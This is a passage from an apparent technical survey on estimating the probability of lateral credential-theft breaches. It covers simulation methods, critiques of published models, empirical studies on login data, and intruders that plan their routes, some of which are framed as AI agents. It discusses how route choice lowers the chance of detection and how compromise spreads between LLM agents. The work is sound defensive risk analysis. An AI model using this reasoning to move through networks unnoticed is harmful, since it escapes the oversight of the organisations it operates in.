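In the example, where p = 0.225 and N = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.004. Roughly 95% of such simulations would give an estimate between 0.217 and 0.233. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The formula does not include network size, so a larger network makes each run slower but does not require more runs.

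Rare breaches are much harder to estimate because the error has to be small relative to p. If p is 0.0001, reducing the standard error to 10% of p takes about a million runs. A simulation of only 10,000 runs would produce one success on average, and has a 37% chance of producing none. If it produces none, the estimate of p is zero, and the formula gives a standard error of zero too. It is safer to conclude from no successes in N runs that p is probably below 3/N, which is 0.0003 here.

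Guaranteeing a given accuracy takes more runs. About 22 million are enough to bring the estimate within 10% of a true value of 0.0001 with 99.9% certainty, according to a formula that Laumanns and Zenklusen use.

Such small probabilities can still matter. A company that runs 10,000 agent sessions a month, each with a 0.0001 chance of reaching the customer database, would average one breach a month.

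### Sampling rare breaches

Suppose the only way to a target requires three credentials, and an intruder finds each independently with probability 0.05. The breach probability is 0.05³ = 0.000125, and plain simulation needs about 800,000 runs to estimate it with a 10% relative error.

Importance sampling makes the rare event more likely in the simulation, then weights the results to correct for the change. For example, the program could let the intruder find each credential with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05, so that one run in eight succeeds. Each success then counts as (0.05/0.5)³ = 0.001 of a breach. The average is still 0.000125, but 700 runs are enough for the same relative error.

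This works well when the analyst knows which events to make more common. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that it is easy to find examples where a plausible choice does much worse than plain simulation. An analyst might favour the one route they expect and make the others rarer than they really are. A run that succeeds by one of those other routes then has an enormous weight. Most simulations would include no such run and give too low an estimate, and the few that did include one would give an estimate that is far too high.

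Splitting divides the breach into stages. *Estimating Residual Connectivity for Random Graphs* (2015) traces the method to Kahn and Harris in 1951 and explains that each stage is easier to estimate than the whole event because its probability, given that the previous stage succeeded, is much larger. For the three credentials, the program could start 1,000 runs, of which about 50 find the first one. It then makes 20 copies of each of those 50 runs, which continue with fresh random draws for whatever has not yet happened. About 50 of the 1,000 copies find the second credential, and after another round of copying, about 50 find the third.

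Each success counts as 1/400 of a breach, because the program copied runs twice, by a factor of 20 each time. The 50 successes therefore count as 50/400 of a breach in 1,000 original runs, which gives an estimated breach probability of 0.000125. The estimate took 3,000 short stages and has a relative error of about 24%. Using 3,000 plain runs instead would most likely produce no successes.

The program needs a way to choose which runs to copy. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls this the importance function, a score for how promising each state is, and notes that finding a good one is difficult. In an authentication graph, the number of steps left to the target is an obvious candidate that can mislead, because a machine two steps away may hold nothing useful, while an administrator may log in every day to one four steps away.

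Laumanns and Zenklusen use a different method for graphs without loops. They first calculate the average number of open paths to the target by adding up the paths' probabilities, which works even when paths share edges. The example network has two paths with probability 0.15 each, so the average is 0.3. The program then picks one path at random, in proportion to its probability, and forces it open. It draws all the other edges as usual, counts the open paths and records one divided by that count.

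With one path forced open in the example, the other is open half the time, so the recorded value is 1 in half of the runs and ½ in the rest. The average is 0.75, which gives an estimated breach probability of 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Every run contains a breach, even when breaches are rare. The method handled some networks with a million nodes, but many authentication graphs do not qualify because machines that share a password form loops.

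Feng and colleagues have since removed that restriction. Their algorithm first estimates the probability of reaching the systems easiest to reach. It saves snapshots of the searches that reached them, then restarts from these snapshots to estimate the probability of reaching harder systems. The work depends on the size of the network and the accuracy required, and does not grow as the breach becomes rarer. It had been an open question since at least 1994 whether such a method existed for general graphs.

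The proof assumes independent edges. To model a shared credential without violating this assumption, the analyst represents it as two nodes, one for stealing it and one for using it, joined by an edge that is open when the credential is valid.

The probability that the target stays safe seems harder to approximate. Feng and colleagues show that a similarly efficient approximation for it would also solve a counting problem that researchers conjecture has no efficient approximation. This matters in a badly exposed network, where the target rarely stays safe.

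### A shortcut that counts paths twice

A formula would be more convenient than simulation because it needs no random runs. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) propose one in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*. Both work at ColorTokens, which sells tools for dividing networks into segments. They give each connection a probability that depends on the service it uses. In their examples, remote desktop access gets 0.9 and a web port gets 0.1. This part of the method is sensible, since an intruder who can control a machine's desktop is much better placed to move on.

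The formula combines routes by a rule called noisy-OR. If two independent routes work with probabilities a and b, at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Tyagi and Murugesan first assign probability 1 to the systems that the intruder can reach in one step. At each further step, they multiply each system's current probability by the probability of each of its outgoing connections, and use noisy-OR to combine the results with the existing probabilities.

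Their rule fails on a chain of three systems in which i leads to j with certainty and j leads to k with probability 0.3. No other route leads to k, so the probability of reaching it from i is 0.3 for any limit of two or more steps. The rule correctly gives 0.3 for two steps, but it gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for three and 0.657 for four. At each extra step, it combines the previous value, which already includes the path through j, with that same path as if it were a separate, independent route.

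The numbers 0.3, 0.51 and 0.657 are the probabilities of at least one success in one, two and three independent attempts, each with a 30% chance. The intruder's attempts on j are not independent, because a credential that is missing from j the first time is still missing when the intruder looks again.

Tyagi and Murugesan allow the analyst to continue until the numbers stop changing, and they correctly prove that the numbers converge. But the limit is 1 for every system that the intruder has any chance of reaching, so the final result depends only on which systems connect to which and no longer on the probabilities.

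The paper's example of a web server, an application server and a database stops at two steps, with a 0.3 chance of getting from the web server to the database. A third step raises that chance to 0.51, above the upper bound that the paper states as a proposition, which stays at 0.3. The proof treats each entry as the probability that at least one path works, but the rule no longer calculates that after the second step. The paper's estimate of the average share of the network lost would rise from 70% at two steps to 78% in the limit, although the network has not changed.

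They do acknowledge that routes may not be independent when an attack uses a single stolen credential. For such cases they suggest taking the most probable route into each system instead of combining the routes by noisy-OR. This changes nothing on the chain, because there is only one route and the rule still combines that route with the old value.

A natural repair is to recalculate each probability from scratch at every step instead of adding to the old value. The chain then stays at 0.3, but the rule overestimates probabilities in loops. Suppose an intruder gets into B with probability 0.3, and B and C each lead to the other with probability 0.9. The only way to C is through B, so C cannot make B any easier to reach. But the repaired rule counts C as a second way into B, so the values for B and C raise each other until B settles at 0.69 instead of 0.3. Even without loops, the rule gives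 0.2775 for the example network because it doesn't account for the shared token.

Bayesian attack graphs correctly account for shared causes. They assign each privilege a probability that the intruder gains it, given the earlier privileges the intruder holds, and work with the joint probability of the whole set. They can also use new evidence, such as an alarm on one server, to revise the other probabilities. Exact calculation again becomes too slow for large networks. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) uses an approximate method in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly exchange estimates, and shows that its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

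### Where the edge probabilities come from

All these methods need a probability for every edge, and many models derive it from vulnerability scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) divides the base score by ten, so a flaw rated 4.3 gets a 43% chance of exploitation. However, the base score measures a flaw's general severity and leaves out the protections on a particular machine. It is also of little use for stolen credentials, because logging in with one requires no software flaw.

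Expert judgement is another source. CySeMoL, a research model from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, calculates the probability of successful attacks on a company's systems from a description of their architecture. It was the forerunner of the commercial tool securiCAD. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), CySeMoL's developers checked it against case studies and the judgement of security professionals. Agreement with professionals is reassuring, but they may share mistaken beliefs about how often attacks succeed.

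Building expertise into software can also introduce ordinary bugs. Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues record one in CySeMoL in *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language*. In one configuration, the calculated probability that an intruder could guess a password online was 0.6. Switching on a check for default passwords should have reduced it to zero, but raised it to 1.

Some models use times instead of probabilities, which captures the timing that bond percolation leaves out. pwnPr3d, another project at KTH, produces a distribution of the time an attacker would need to compromise each system. *A Method for Assigning Probability Distributions in Attack Simulation Languages*, by Xiong, Hacks and Lagerström, covers how to choose such distributions for individual steps. A simulation can draw a time for every step and find the quickest route to the target. The share of runs in which that route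 takes less than 30 days estimates the probability of a breach within 30 days by an intruder who takes the quickest route.

A company can get data about its own network from logs and security products. Login records can indicate where credentials are, but seldom whether an intruder could have stolen them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes Malcoda, a system that automatically builds its graph from data from installed security products. In a virtual company network, the probabilities it calculated rose and fell with an intrusion detector's alerts. This is some evidence that Malcoda responds to relevant events, but an alert is not a breach, so the test does not show whether breaches happen in about 30% of the cases where it calculates a 30% probability.

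### Why the inputs matter more than the runs

A company can measure some of these quantities directly, for instance by searching its agents' sandboxes for working tokens. Suppose the 0.3 in the example came from such a search, which found an exposed token in 3 of 10 sandboxes. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.11 to 0.60. With the other inputs fixed, the breach probability could range from 0.08 to 0.45. Finding tokens in 30 of 100 sandboxes would narrow that range to between 0.16 and 0.30. The sampling error from 10,000 simulation runs is much smaller, about 0.008 either way.

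Errors also compound along a route. If an analyst estimates the probability of success at each of five steps as 0.8 and the true value is 0.6, the calculated probability for the whole route is 0.33, while the true probability is 0.08.

One way to show uncertainty about the edge probabilities is to simulate in two layers. The outer layer repeatedly draws a plausible set of edge probabilities, and the inner layer estimates the breach probability for each set. The analyst then reports the spread of those estimates. If the same doubtful guess applies to many machines, each outer draw should use one value for all of them. Drawing a separate value for each machine lets the errors cancel out and makes the result look more certain than it is.

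Sammartino and Pasquini (2026), in *HAVE*, show how much the inputs can matter. They simulated a network of five systems in which two routes from the internet meet at an internal server, which leads to the control screen of an industrial plant. When they divided CVSS scores by ten and used the results as probabilities, 10,000 runs gave a breach probability of 0.398 (standard error about 0.005). They then changed only the conversion from scores to probabilities. Squaring the values gave 0.140 and taking their square roots gave 0.647, and the scoring system provides no basis for treating any of these conversions as more correct than the others.

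They also measured how often attacks worked by running known exploits against test programs, restoring the machine to the same state before each attempt. When these measured rates largely replaced the scores, the breach probability was 0.891. Changing the conversion moved it only between 0.831 and 0.935, because the scores now had little weight. Since the network was invented and the rates came mostly from programs written for the experiment, 0.891 does not describe any real plant.

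The measurements show that the same score can cover very different risks. A real flaw in sudo, a program that gives Linux users administrator rights, has a score of 7.8. The exploit worked in all 50 attempts with memory protections switched off, and in none of 100 with the default protections on.

Comparisons between defences can be more reliable than the probabilities themselves. In the example network, removing the credential for T from C cuts the breach probability by a third, from 0.225 to 0.15, and the proportion is the same whatever the chance of finding the token. This holds only because that chance affects both routes equally. But in the network that Sammartino and Pasquini simulated, the first route to the internal server had a 75% chance of working and the second 54%, based on the scores. With the measured rates, the first had about a 1% chance and the second 95%, so a defender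 who trusted the scores would have closed the wrong route first.

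## Simulations on recorded login data

Four studies have simulated credential theft using login records from real networks. None of them had data on how often a theft succeeds, and they filled the other gaps in the records in different ways. All four networks predate AI agents, so the logins belong to people and conventional automated programs.

### Reach in a very large organisation

*Heat-ray* uses the largest network. Dunagan and colleagues combined 8.5 days of login records from March 2007 with a scan of who had administrator rights on each machine. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million edges. Most edges linked an account to a group it belonged to, because the organisation often gave administrator rights to whole groups. An intruder moves from a machine to an account logged in there, and then to every machine where that account or one of its groups has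 administrator rights.

Dunagan and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 machines that somebody had logged in to and traced every path from each. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines. The paper withholds exact figures above 1,000 for confidentiality, so the true reach could be anywhere from just over 1,000 machines to most of the network. The calculation assumes that every theft succeeds, so it gives an intruder's possible reach rather than the probability of a breach.

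It also ignores the time of each login, on the assumption that people keep returning to the same machines. To see how much this mattered, the researchers tried the opposite extreme, letting the intruder steal a credential only at the moment its owner logged in and counting only logins during the 8.5 days. For the median of 100 starting machines, the intruder still had over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days. Bond percolation can't produce figures like these because it leaves out time. These figures do, however, assume that the intruder acts instantly on each machine and that nobody notices.

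Heat-ray is a program that suggests which permissions and logins to remove. At first, 981 of 1,000 sampled machines led to more than 1,000 others. The first 78 changes cut that number to 453. Nine of them took administrator rights away from overly large groups, and the other 69 modified automated scripts that had been logging in to many machines with a powerful account. After ten rounds of suggestions, the number was down to 41.

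The researchers themselves decided which suggestions were acceptable, using guidelines they wrote after working with the organisation's administrators. They then calculated the improvement on the graph. The figure of 41 is therefore a forecast of what the organisation would achieve if it made every change and people's logins otherwise stayed the same.

### Credential caching at Los Alamos

Hagberg and colleagues asked whether a network becomes safer if each computer keeps fewer credentials. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published their data as *Anonymized User-Computer Authentication Associations in Time* (2014). The data cover 708 million successful logins over nine months by 11,362 users on 22,284 computers at the laboratory.

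Hagberg and colleagues analyzed single workdays of ten hours, the default lifetime of a Kerberos ticket. On one of these days, 8,272 users logged in to 9,857 computers. About nine in ten computers had only one user, while a few had more than 1,000. The researchers put the credentials and computers in a two-sided graph and measured its largest connected component, the largest set of computers and credentials connected by paths.

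They then replayed the day with a limit on how many credentials each computer could keep. When a new user logged in to a full computer, the computer dropped its oldest credential. The largest component shrank gradually as they lowered the limit. It did not shrink suddenly around four credentials per computer, which is roughly the threshold for a random graph of about the same size. It fell below a tenth of its original size only at a limit of two, which they thought impractical.

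A few accounts log in to a great many computers, which keeps the graph connected even when each computer stores few credentials. According to Hagberg and colleagues, these accounts often belong to automated services for monitoring, configuration or backups. They are the closest thing in the data to the shared service accounts that many organisations now give to AI agents. In an earlier four-month sample from the same laboratory, Kent and Liebrock found that administrators also used many computers, 67 on average compared with 20 for other users. Because of their graphs, the laboratory changed the trust arrangements for some servers where administrators' credentials had been accumulating unnoticed.

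A sudden change did appear when Hagberg and colleagues also limited how many computers each user could be logged in to at once. The largest component had 26 computers with both limits set at three and 1,476 with both at five. They recommend a limit of four or fewer and call the method easy to implement, but the sharp improvement depends on limiting users' logins, which they admit may not be practical.

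Even then, the limit may do little against an intruder who stays all day. It restricts only how many credentials a computer holds at one time, so the intruder can copy each one before the computer drops it. People would also have to log in again more often, which would put new credentials on the computers, but the experiment assumes that they behave as before.

The size of a component is only a rough guide to reach. The graph is built as if every login left a credential that an intruder could steal and use to take over any other computer the credential's owner had logged in to, which makes the component too large. But the graph also omits computers that a credential would open if nobody used it there that day, and this makes the component too small.

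### D2M and its invented credentials

D2M, by Freitas and colleagues, is the only one of the four studies that estimates a breach probability. It uses 30 days of logins from two Microsoft networks, with 100 and 2,039 machines, and from Los Alamos, with 14,813. An arrow from one machine to another means that somebody logged in from the first to the second. Los Alamos has about 15 outgoing arrows per machine, and the Microsoft networks have 2.8 and 1.9 respectively. (The paper's own averages are twice as high because they count every arrow at both ends.)

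The records did not show which credentials each machine held, so the researchers placed them at random. Every machine starts with an ordinary user's credential. The program then replaces some of these with credentials for three ranks of administrator, at one of three levels of strictness that the researchers chose with security experts:

| Credential | Loose | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local administrator | 1 machine in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |
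| Network administrator | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Domain administrator | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 80 |

Higher ranks can overwrite lower ones, so the final number of lower-ranking credentials is somewhat smaller than the table gives.

The intruder starts on a random machine that has only a user's credential. They can enter another machine if the credential on it is at most one rank above the best they have collected. The target is the domain controller, which the records did not identify. The researchers assumed it was the machine with the highest PageRank, a score designed for web pages that favours pages with many links from other high-scoring pages.

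Freitas and colleagues tried three strategies. The random one picks an untried neighbour of any machine the intruder has already entered. The other two are for an intruder who knows the network's layout, and favour either neighbours with a high PageRank or those with many connections.

In all three strategies, the intruder has a 15% chance at each move of jumping to a random machine that has only a user's credential, whether or not any login connects to it. The jump represents discoveries such as finding a remote machine's details in a plain text file. The 15% figure comes from work on ranking web pages, so it does not estimate how often intruders make such discoveries, and the paper reports no results for other values. The random strategy at Los Alamos with loose credentials had an average path of 45 machines, and roughly seven of the moves on a path of that length would be jumps.

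For a network G and strictness level h, the score is

L(G, h) = the average of f(G, d, v) over credential placements d and starting machines v

where f is 1 if the intruder reaches the domain controller and 0 otherwise. The overall score, L(G), is the plain average of the scores for the three levels, since nobody knew how common each level was in practice.

The researchers aimed for 200 different successful paths and 50 random placements for each strategy and level, but stopped if they reached 10,000 failures first. They do not explain how they counted a success that repeated an earlier path. Leaving out these repeats would make the scores too low, especially in the 100-machine network, which has fewer different paths to find.

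| Network | Loose | Medium | Strict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 100 machines | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Microsoft, 2,039 machines | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Los Alamos, 14,813 machines | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.976 |

### How far to trust the D2M scores

The overall score of 0.525 is an average, and no individual case scores close to it. In the smallest network, the intruder gets through about four times in five at two of the three levels and never at the third.

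Freitas and colleagues conclude that stricter control of credentials generally makes a network less vulnerable, but the vulnerability score falls substantially only in the smallest network, and even there it rises slightly between the loose and medium levels. At Los Alamos the score rises from 0.967 to 0.981. The paper gives no standard errors, and only the random strategy finished within the computing budget at the strict level, so it is safest to conclude that strictness made no difference at Los Alamos.

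The model's rules help to explain this. An administrator's credential on a machine is useful to an intruder who gets in, but it also makes the machine harder to enter. Stricter placement therefore removes some of the credentials worth stealing and some of the barriers to entry. In a real network, the credentials left on a machine don't determine who can log in to it, so removing them would not make the machine easier to enter.

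The second Microsoft network scores very low partly because of how runs end. A run ends when the intruder has no neighbours left to try, even though a random jump could have taken them further, so an intruder who starts on a machine with no outgoing logins fails at once. This probably happens often in a network with fewer than two outgoing arrows per machine.

The data are too limited to show whether the fall to zero in the smallest network is a percolation threshold. Establishing one would take many levels of strictness and networks of several sizes. This network has only 100 machines and was simulated at three levels, and the two larger networks show no such fall.

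Random placement also seems unlikely to produce a score of exactly zero. With 100 machines, the medium level puts a domain administrator's credential on two machines and the strict level on one. In the paper's account of an attack, the intruder needs one of these credentials before entering the domain controller. If two credentials give an 80% success rate, one should give at least 40%, other things being equal. The lower ranks of administrator credential also became about half as common, which may have left the intruder without the intermediate steps. Alternatively, the program may handle a single domain credential differently.

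The paper's claim that informed intruders generally take shorter paths is broadly right. Path length here counts every machine the intruder entered on the way to the domain controller, including useless ones. The results allow 14 comparisons with the random strategy, and the informed strategy took a shorter path in ten, an equal one in two and a longer one in two. With loose credentials at Los Alamos, the informed strategies averaged 22 and 18 machines, against 45 for the random one. At the medium level there, the strategy of favouring machines with many connections averaged 128 machines, against 90 for the random one.

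These figures include only successful attacks, and the published scores pool the strategies, so they can't show whether an informed intruder succeeds more often. Separate scores for each strategy would probably not help much, because the intruder in D2M never loses a machine, runs out of time or gets caught. Without the random jumps, the intruder would end up with the same machines regardless of the order in which they were tried, so knowing the layout could save moves but could not turn a failed attack into a successful one.

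### Connection without reach

Powell had better information about credentials because he collected the actual administrator rights on a Windows network. In the network's graph of standing permissions, described earlier, 2,499 of the 3,389 systems are all connected if we ignore the direction of the links, but an intruder reaches only 2.9 other systems on average.

A simpler network shows how both can be true. Suppose 1,000 desktops each hold a credential for the same server, and the server holds none for the desktops. If we ignore which way each credential gives access, all 1,001 systems are connected, because every desktop is linked to the server. But an intruder who starts on a desktop can reach only the server, and one who starts on the server can't reach any other system.

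The average reach rose from 2.9 systems to 373 when Powell added the credentials of administrators with active sessions, meaning logins that had left credentials to steal. He found these credentials on 362 systems, using seven days of logs and a set of rules about which types of login leave credentials behind.

Few starting points are close to that average. About a tenth of the systems had such a session. If an intruder could reach almost the whole network from each of these and almost nothing from the others, the average would be about 360. Powell also found that only 35 of roughly 2,000 local administrator accounts could reach any active session through standing permissions. An intruder on an ordinary workstation would therefore usually gain little, but one on a workstation where an administrator had recently logged in could gain access to thousands of systems.

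### Spreaders, escalators and gatekeepers

Powell also looked for "spreaders", his term for individual systems with unusually good access to others. He identified them with five measures, including how many other systems each one could reach and how long the chains to those systems were. The graph of standing permissions contained 56 spreaders, all of them workstations. The network had nearly 2,000 workstations, so an intruder who got into one through a malicious email would have about a 3% chance of landing on a spreader.

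Two of the spreaders could each reach 80 other systems. One could enter 73 of them directly and reach the rest in at most two steps. The other could enter only 26 directly and reached the rest through chains of up to five steps. An administrator reviewing the second account alone would find nothing very alarming, because most of its reach depended on permissions that other accounts held.

Powell then tested what would happen if the organisation stopped local accounts from logging in remotely. The system with the long chains would be able to reach 3 systems instead of 80, but the one with broad direct access would still reach 67. The measure would break up chains of local accounts but do little about large groups, because accounts would keep the administrator rights they hold through groups.

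For active sessions, Powell looked at what he calls escalators, which are systems with one administrator's session from which one more step leads to the session of an administrator with wider access. He tested Remote Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps credentials off the remote machine when someone logs in to it, by assuming that every system used it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
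| **Stopping remote logins by local accounts** (standing permissions only) | | |
| Average number of systems within reach | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Longest chain, in steps | 5 | 2 |
| **Remote Credential Guard on every system** (with active sessions) | | |
| Average number of systems within reach | 373 | 270 |
| Escalators | 348 | 262 |
| Exposed sessions of domain administrators | 35 | 25 |
| Systems one step from such a session | 149 | 94 |

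Remote Credential Guard cut the average reach by more than a quarter, but it helped servers most. Before the change, 78 workstations were one step from a domain administrator's session, so an intruder who broke into a random workstation had about a 4% chance of landing on one of them. Powell found that this risk stayed the same, so the lower average did not mean better protection against malicious emails. The calculation also assumes that the feature always works, although Powell describes tools that can capture credentials before it protects them.

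Gatekeepers are the systems an intruder is most likely to pass through on the way to a target. To find them, Powell assumed that the intruder knows the shortest route. Of the 35 domain administrators' sessions, 16 could be reached from other systems, about 230 in all. A standard measure counts the shortest routes to any target that pass through a given system. It identified a system that 36 others could enter and that led to seven targets. It missed a system that 132 others could enter, because that system led to only one target. An intruder needs only one domain administrator's credential, so Powell changed the measure to consider each target separately. The changed measure identified seven gatekeepers, including the system that 132 others could enter.

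Powell also tried a version in which defenders have a 10% chance of noticing the intruder and ending the attack each time it enters a new system. At that rate, they would stop 27% of intruders within three moves. Distant systems then matter less, and the number of gatekeepers for the company's mail server fell from five to two. Powell treats the 10% as a setting that defenders can adjust according to how far from the target they want to watch, and he doesn't claim that it matches how often they catch intruders.

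### Checking the models against intrusions

The studies by Powell and by Dunagan and colleagues used real data on administrator rights, but they assumed that every theft succeeds and calculated reach rather than the probability of a breach. Freitas and colleagues estimated a probability, but with invented credentials. None of these studies compared its results with actual breaches. Freitas and colleagues explain that investigators usually uncover only part of an attack, and that organisations often keep incident reports secret.

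Data on real permissions has become easier to obtain. Tools such as BloodHound build graphs from a company's own directory of accounts and permissions. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the graphs that companies now use back to Heat-ray and describes analysing them as standard practice. What is still missing is mostly data on how often each step succeeds.

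Two recent studies make only limited progress on that question. Tyagi and Murugesan mention results from several company networks in their abstract, but the paper gives no figures for them. In its one field example, remote desktop access connected nearly every pair of machines, while a port for one application connected very few. Sammartino and Pasquini measured success rates through repeated trials, but they tested software flaws rather than credential theft, and they used an invented network. They point out that commercial products already run attack scenarios on live networks and report whether each one passed or failed. Repeating such tests for credential theft could supply some of the missing probabilities.

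Another release of Los Alamos data already allows a partial check against an intrusion. According to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), it covers 58 days, 12,425 users and 17,684 computers, and includes the activity of a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission. *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025) notes that labels identify each of the red team's logins, all of which fall in the first 30 days.

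Researchers have mostly used data like these to detect intruders. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) describes the usual approach as building a graph of logins or network traffic and looking for anomalies in it. Detecting suspicious logins is a different problem from estimating how far an intruder is likely to get.

To test a model of reach, researchers could build the graph without the red team's logins, start the simulated intruder where the red team started, and compare the machines it enters with those the red team entered. This would show whether the model predicts roughly the right machines. It would not be enough to check a breach probability of 0.5, because that would take many separate intrusions and the data contain only one exercise.

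## What changes when the intruder plans

The intruder in Powell's basic model moves at random to any system within reach. Few real intruders work this way, and a capable AI agent has no reason to. A planner chooses steps that help it reach a goal. Under some conditions, contagion models still give a firm limit on what a planner can do.

### The most an intruder can reach

Suppose the network does not change, and a single attempt on each edge settles whether it works. We can then draw the state of every edge at random before the intruder starts, as a Monte Carlo run does. The open edges lead from the starting system to a fixed set of others, the cluster that Newman equated with the final outbreak. An intruder who tries every edge they come to ends up with the whole cluster. A planner may try the edges in a better order, but cannot get into a system outside the cluster because that would require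 crossing a closed edge.

Percolation therefore gives an upper limit on a planner's reach, and the simulated breach probability is an upper limit on the planner's chance of success. These limits hold even if the edges depend on one another, as long as the intruder's choices do not change the edges. The error that Kenah and Robins found in Newman's mapping affects the calculated chance of a large outbreak, but not these limits.

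An intruder who runs out of time or gets caught will fall short of the limit, but one who plans will usually get closer to it than one who explores at random. The limit can be wrong if a second attempt can succeed after the first fails, if a system requires two credentials at once, or if the intruder can create new connections.

### Effort and detection

Suppose each action has a 2% chance of being detected. A planner who needs 4 actions has a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of going unnoticed, while a random explorer who needs 200 has a 2% chance. If the explorer is instead equally likely to need any number of actions from 1 to 400, the average is still about 200, but the chance of going unnoticed rises to 12% because the explorer sometimes gets lucky and needs only a few.

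*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models a defender who checks the network at random times. The intruder makes two moves per check on average, so the chance of completing n moves before the next check is (2/3)ⁿ, or 44% for a two-step route and 13% for a five-step route. Every move in this model succeeds if there is time for it, so the difference is due entirely to the route's length.

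Detection also affects which route to try first. Suppose an intruder has two independent routes to a target and can try each once:

| Route | Works | Fails unnoticed | Gets the intruder caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Noisy | 60% | 10% | 30% |

An intruder who tries the quiet route first succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.77. Trying the noisy route first gives 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65, even though that route is more likely to work. Choosing the order by a coin flip gives 0.71. The percolation estimate, which leaves out the risk of being caught before the second attempt, is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80. An intruder who plans stays below that limit but gets closer to it than one who chooses at random.

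### Finding a route without a map

Planning helps an intruder little without information. *Routing Complexity of Faulty Networks* (Angel, Benjamini and colleagues, 2018) studies networks whose links fail at random and counts how many links a searcher must test to find a working route between two points. A local searcher, like an intruder with no map, can test only links from places they have already reached.

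On a grid, whenever a giant component exists, the average number of tests a local search needs to find a path between two points grows only in proportion to the distance between them.

An n-dimensional hypercube is very different. Each node has a label of n zeros and ones, and links to the n nodes whose labels differ from its own in one digit. A giant component appears once each link works with probability slightly above 1/n. Between that threshold and about 1/√n, fairly short routes exist between most nodes in the giant component, but local search is impractical on a large hypercube because the number of tests needed to find a route grows exponentially with a power of n. With 100 dimensions, this range runs from roughly 1% to 10%.

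This result applies to every local search method, however clever. In that range, the working links around the target look like a tree with the target at its root. A searcher from outside arrives among an enormous number of branch tips, and hardly any of them connect to the root.

A searcher who can test links anywhere may need far fewer tests than a local searcher. Angel and colleagues give the example of two binary trees that share their tips. The number of tests needed to get from one root to the other grows exponentially with the depth of the trees for a local searcher, but only linearly for a searcher who can test matching links in both trees together. On a random network of n systems with a fixed average number of links per system, a local searcher needs about √n times as many tests as an unrestricted one, or roughly 100 times as many for a network of 10,000 systems.

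Intruders in Windows networks can often get a map of attack paths. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that real attackers use Active Directory attack graphs, and that BloodHound will produce a shortest path from a given entry point to a domain administrator.

Some evidence also suggests that routes in such networks are easy to find. In *Limited Query Graph Connectivity Test*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) considered a searcher who can test any edge and stops after finding a working route or proving that none exists. They proved that calculating the lowest possible average number of tests is #P-hard. Yet on four graphs of Windows networks, where each edge had a 50% chance of working, good strategies limited to ten tests needed only about two to four on average.

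These numbers do not directly measure an intruder's effort, because the searcher in the model is a defender asking an administrator which permissions can safely be removed, and because a search that quickly proves there is no route also counts as short. Still, the numbers suggest that the hypercube is a poor guide to company networks, where a few heavily connected accounts and groups create many short routes. An intruder with a map of such a network probably won't have to search for long.

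### One target

An epidemic threshold describes average growth across a network and may reveal little about the danger to one system. If R is 0.5, an intrusion compromises two systems on average, counting the first. The same network may contain a chain of four steps from a developer's laptop to the customer database, each with a 0.9 chance of working. An intruder who follows it from the laptop reaches the database with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In a company with 10,000 systems, this chain adds less than 0.001 to the average number of systems compromised from a random starting point.

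*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also separates these questions. It uses a graph of paths to find out whether compromise can spread between agents, and a reproduction matrix to find out whether it tends to grow. The matrix gives the average number of agents of each class that one compromised agent goes on to compromise. In an invented example with two classes, R is 0.75 within one class and 0.45 within the other, but agents also compromise agents of the other class, which brings the overall R to 1.09.

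Added controls cut the overall R to 0.38, so the spread dies out. But by the same matrix, a compromised agent of the first class would still lead to about 0.7 more on average. That may be enough if one of them holds the credential the intruder wants.

For a single target, it makes more sense to look for the route most likely to succeed, which is often a short one. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) explains that a shortest path takes less time and gives fewer chances of failure. But counting steps can mislead when some are much harder than others. A route of two steps that each work half the time succeeds 25% of the time, far less often than the chain of four.

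A planner may also be able to choose where to start. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) compares random and strategic attacks on people who share confidential documents with their contacts. The attacker breaks into one person's system and takes every document there. In the paper's star-shaped network, 100 people are each linked only to one central person, with a 20% chance of sharing along each link. The central person has 21 documents on average, and each of the others has about 5. Without protection, a random attack takes 5.3 documents on average, and a strategic attack, which targets the central person, takes 21.

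The same applies to stolen credentials. An email to a random workstation in Powell's network had about a 3% chance of reaching a spreader, but an intruder who knew which workstations were spreaders could email their users directly.

### Retries and waiting

If each of fifty independent attempts has a 5% chance of working, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. A model that allows one attempt per edge would give 0.05. But if the first attempt failed because somebody had revoked the token, the other 49 will fail too.

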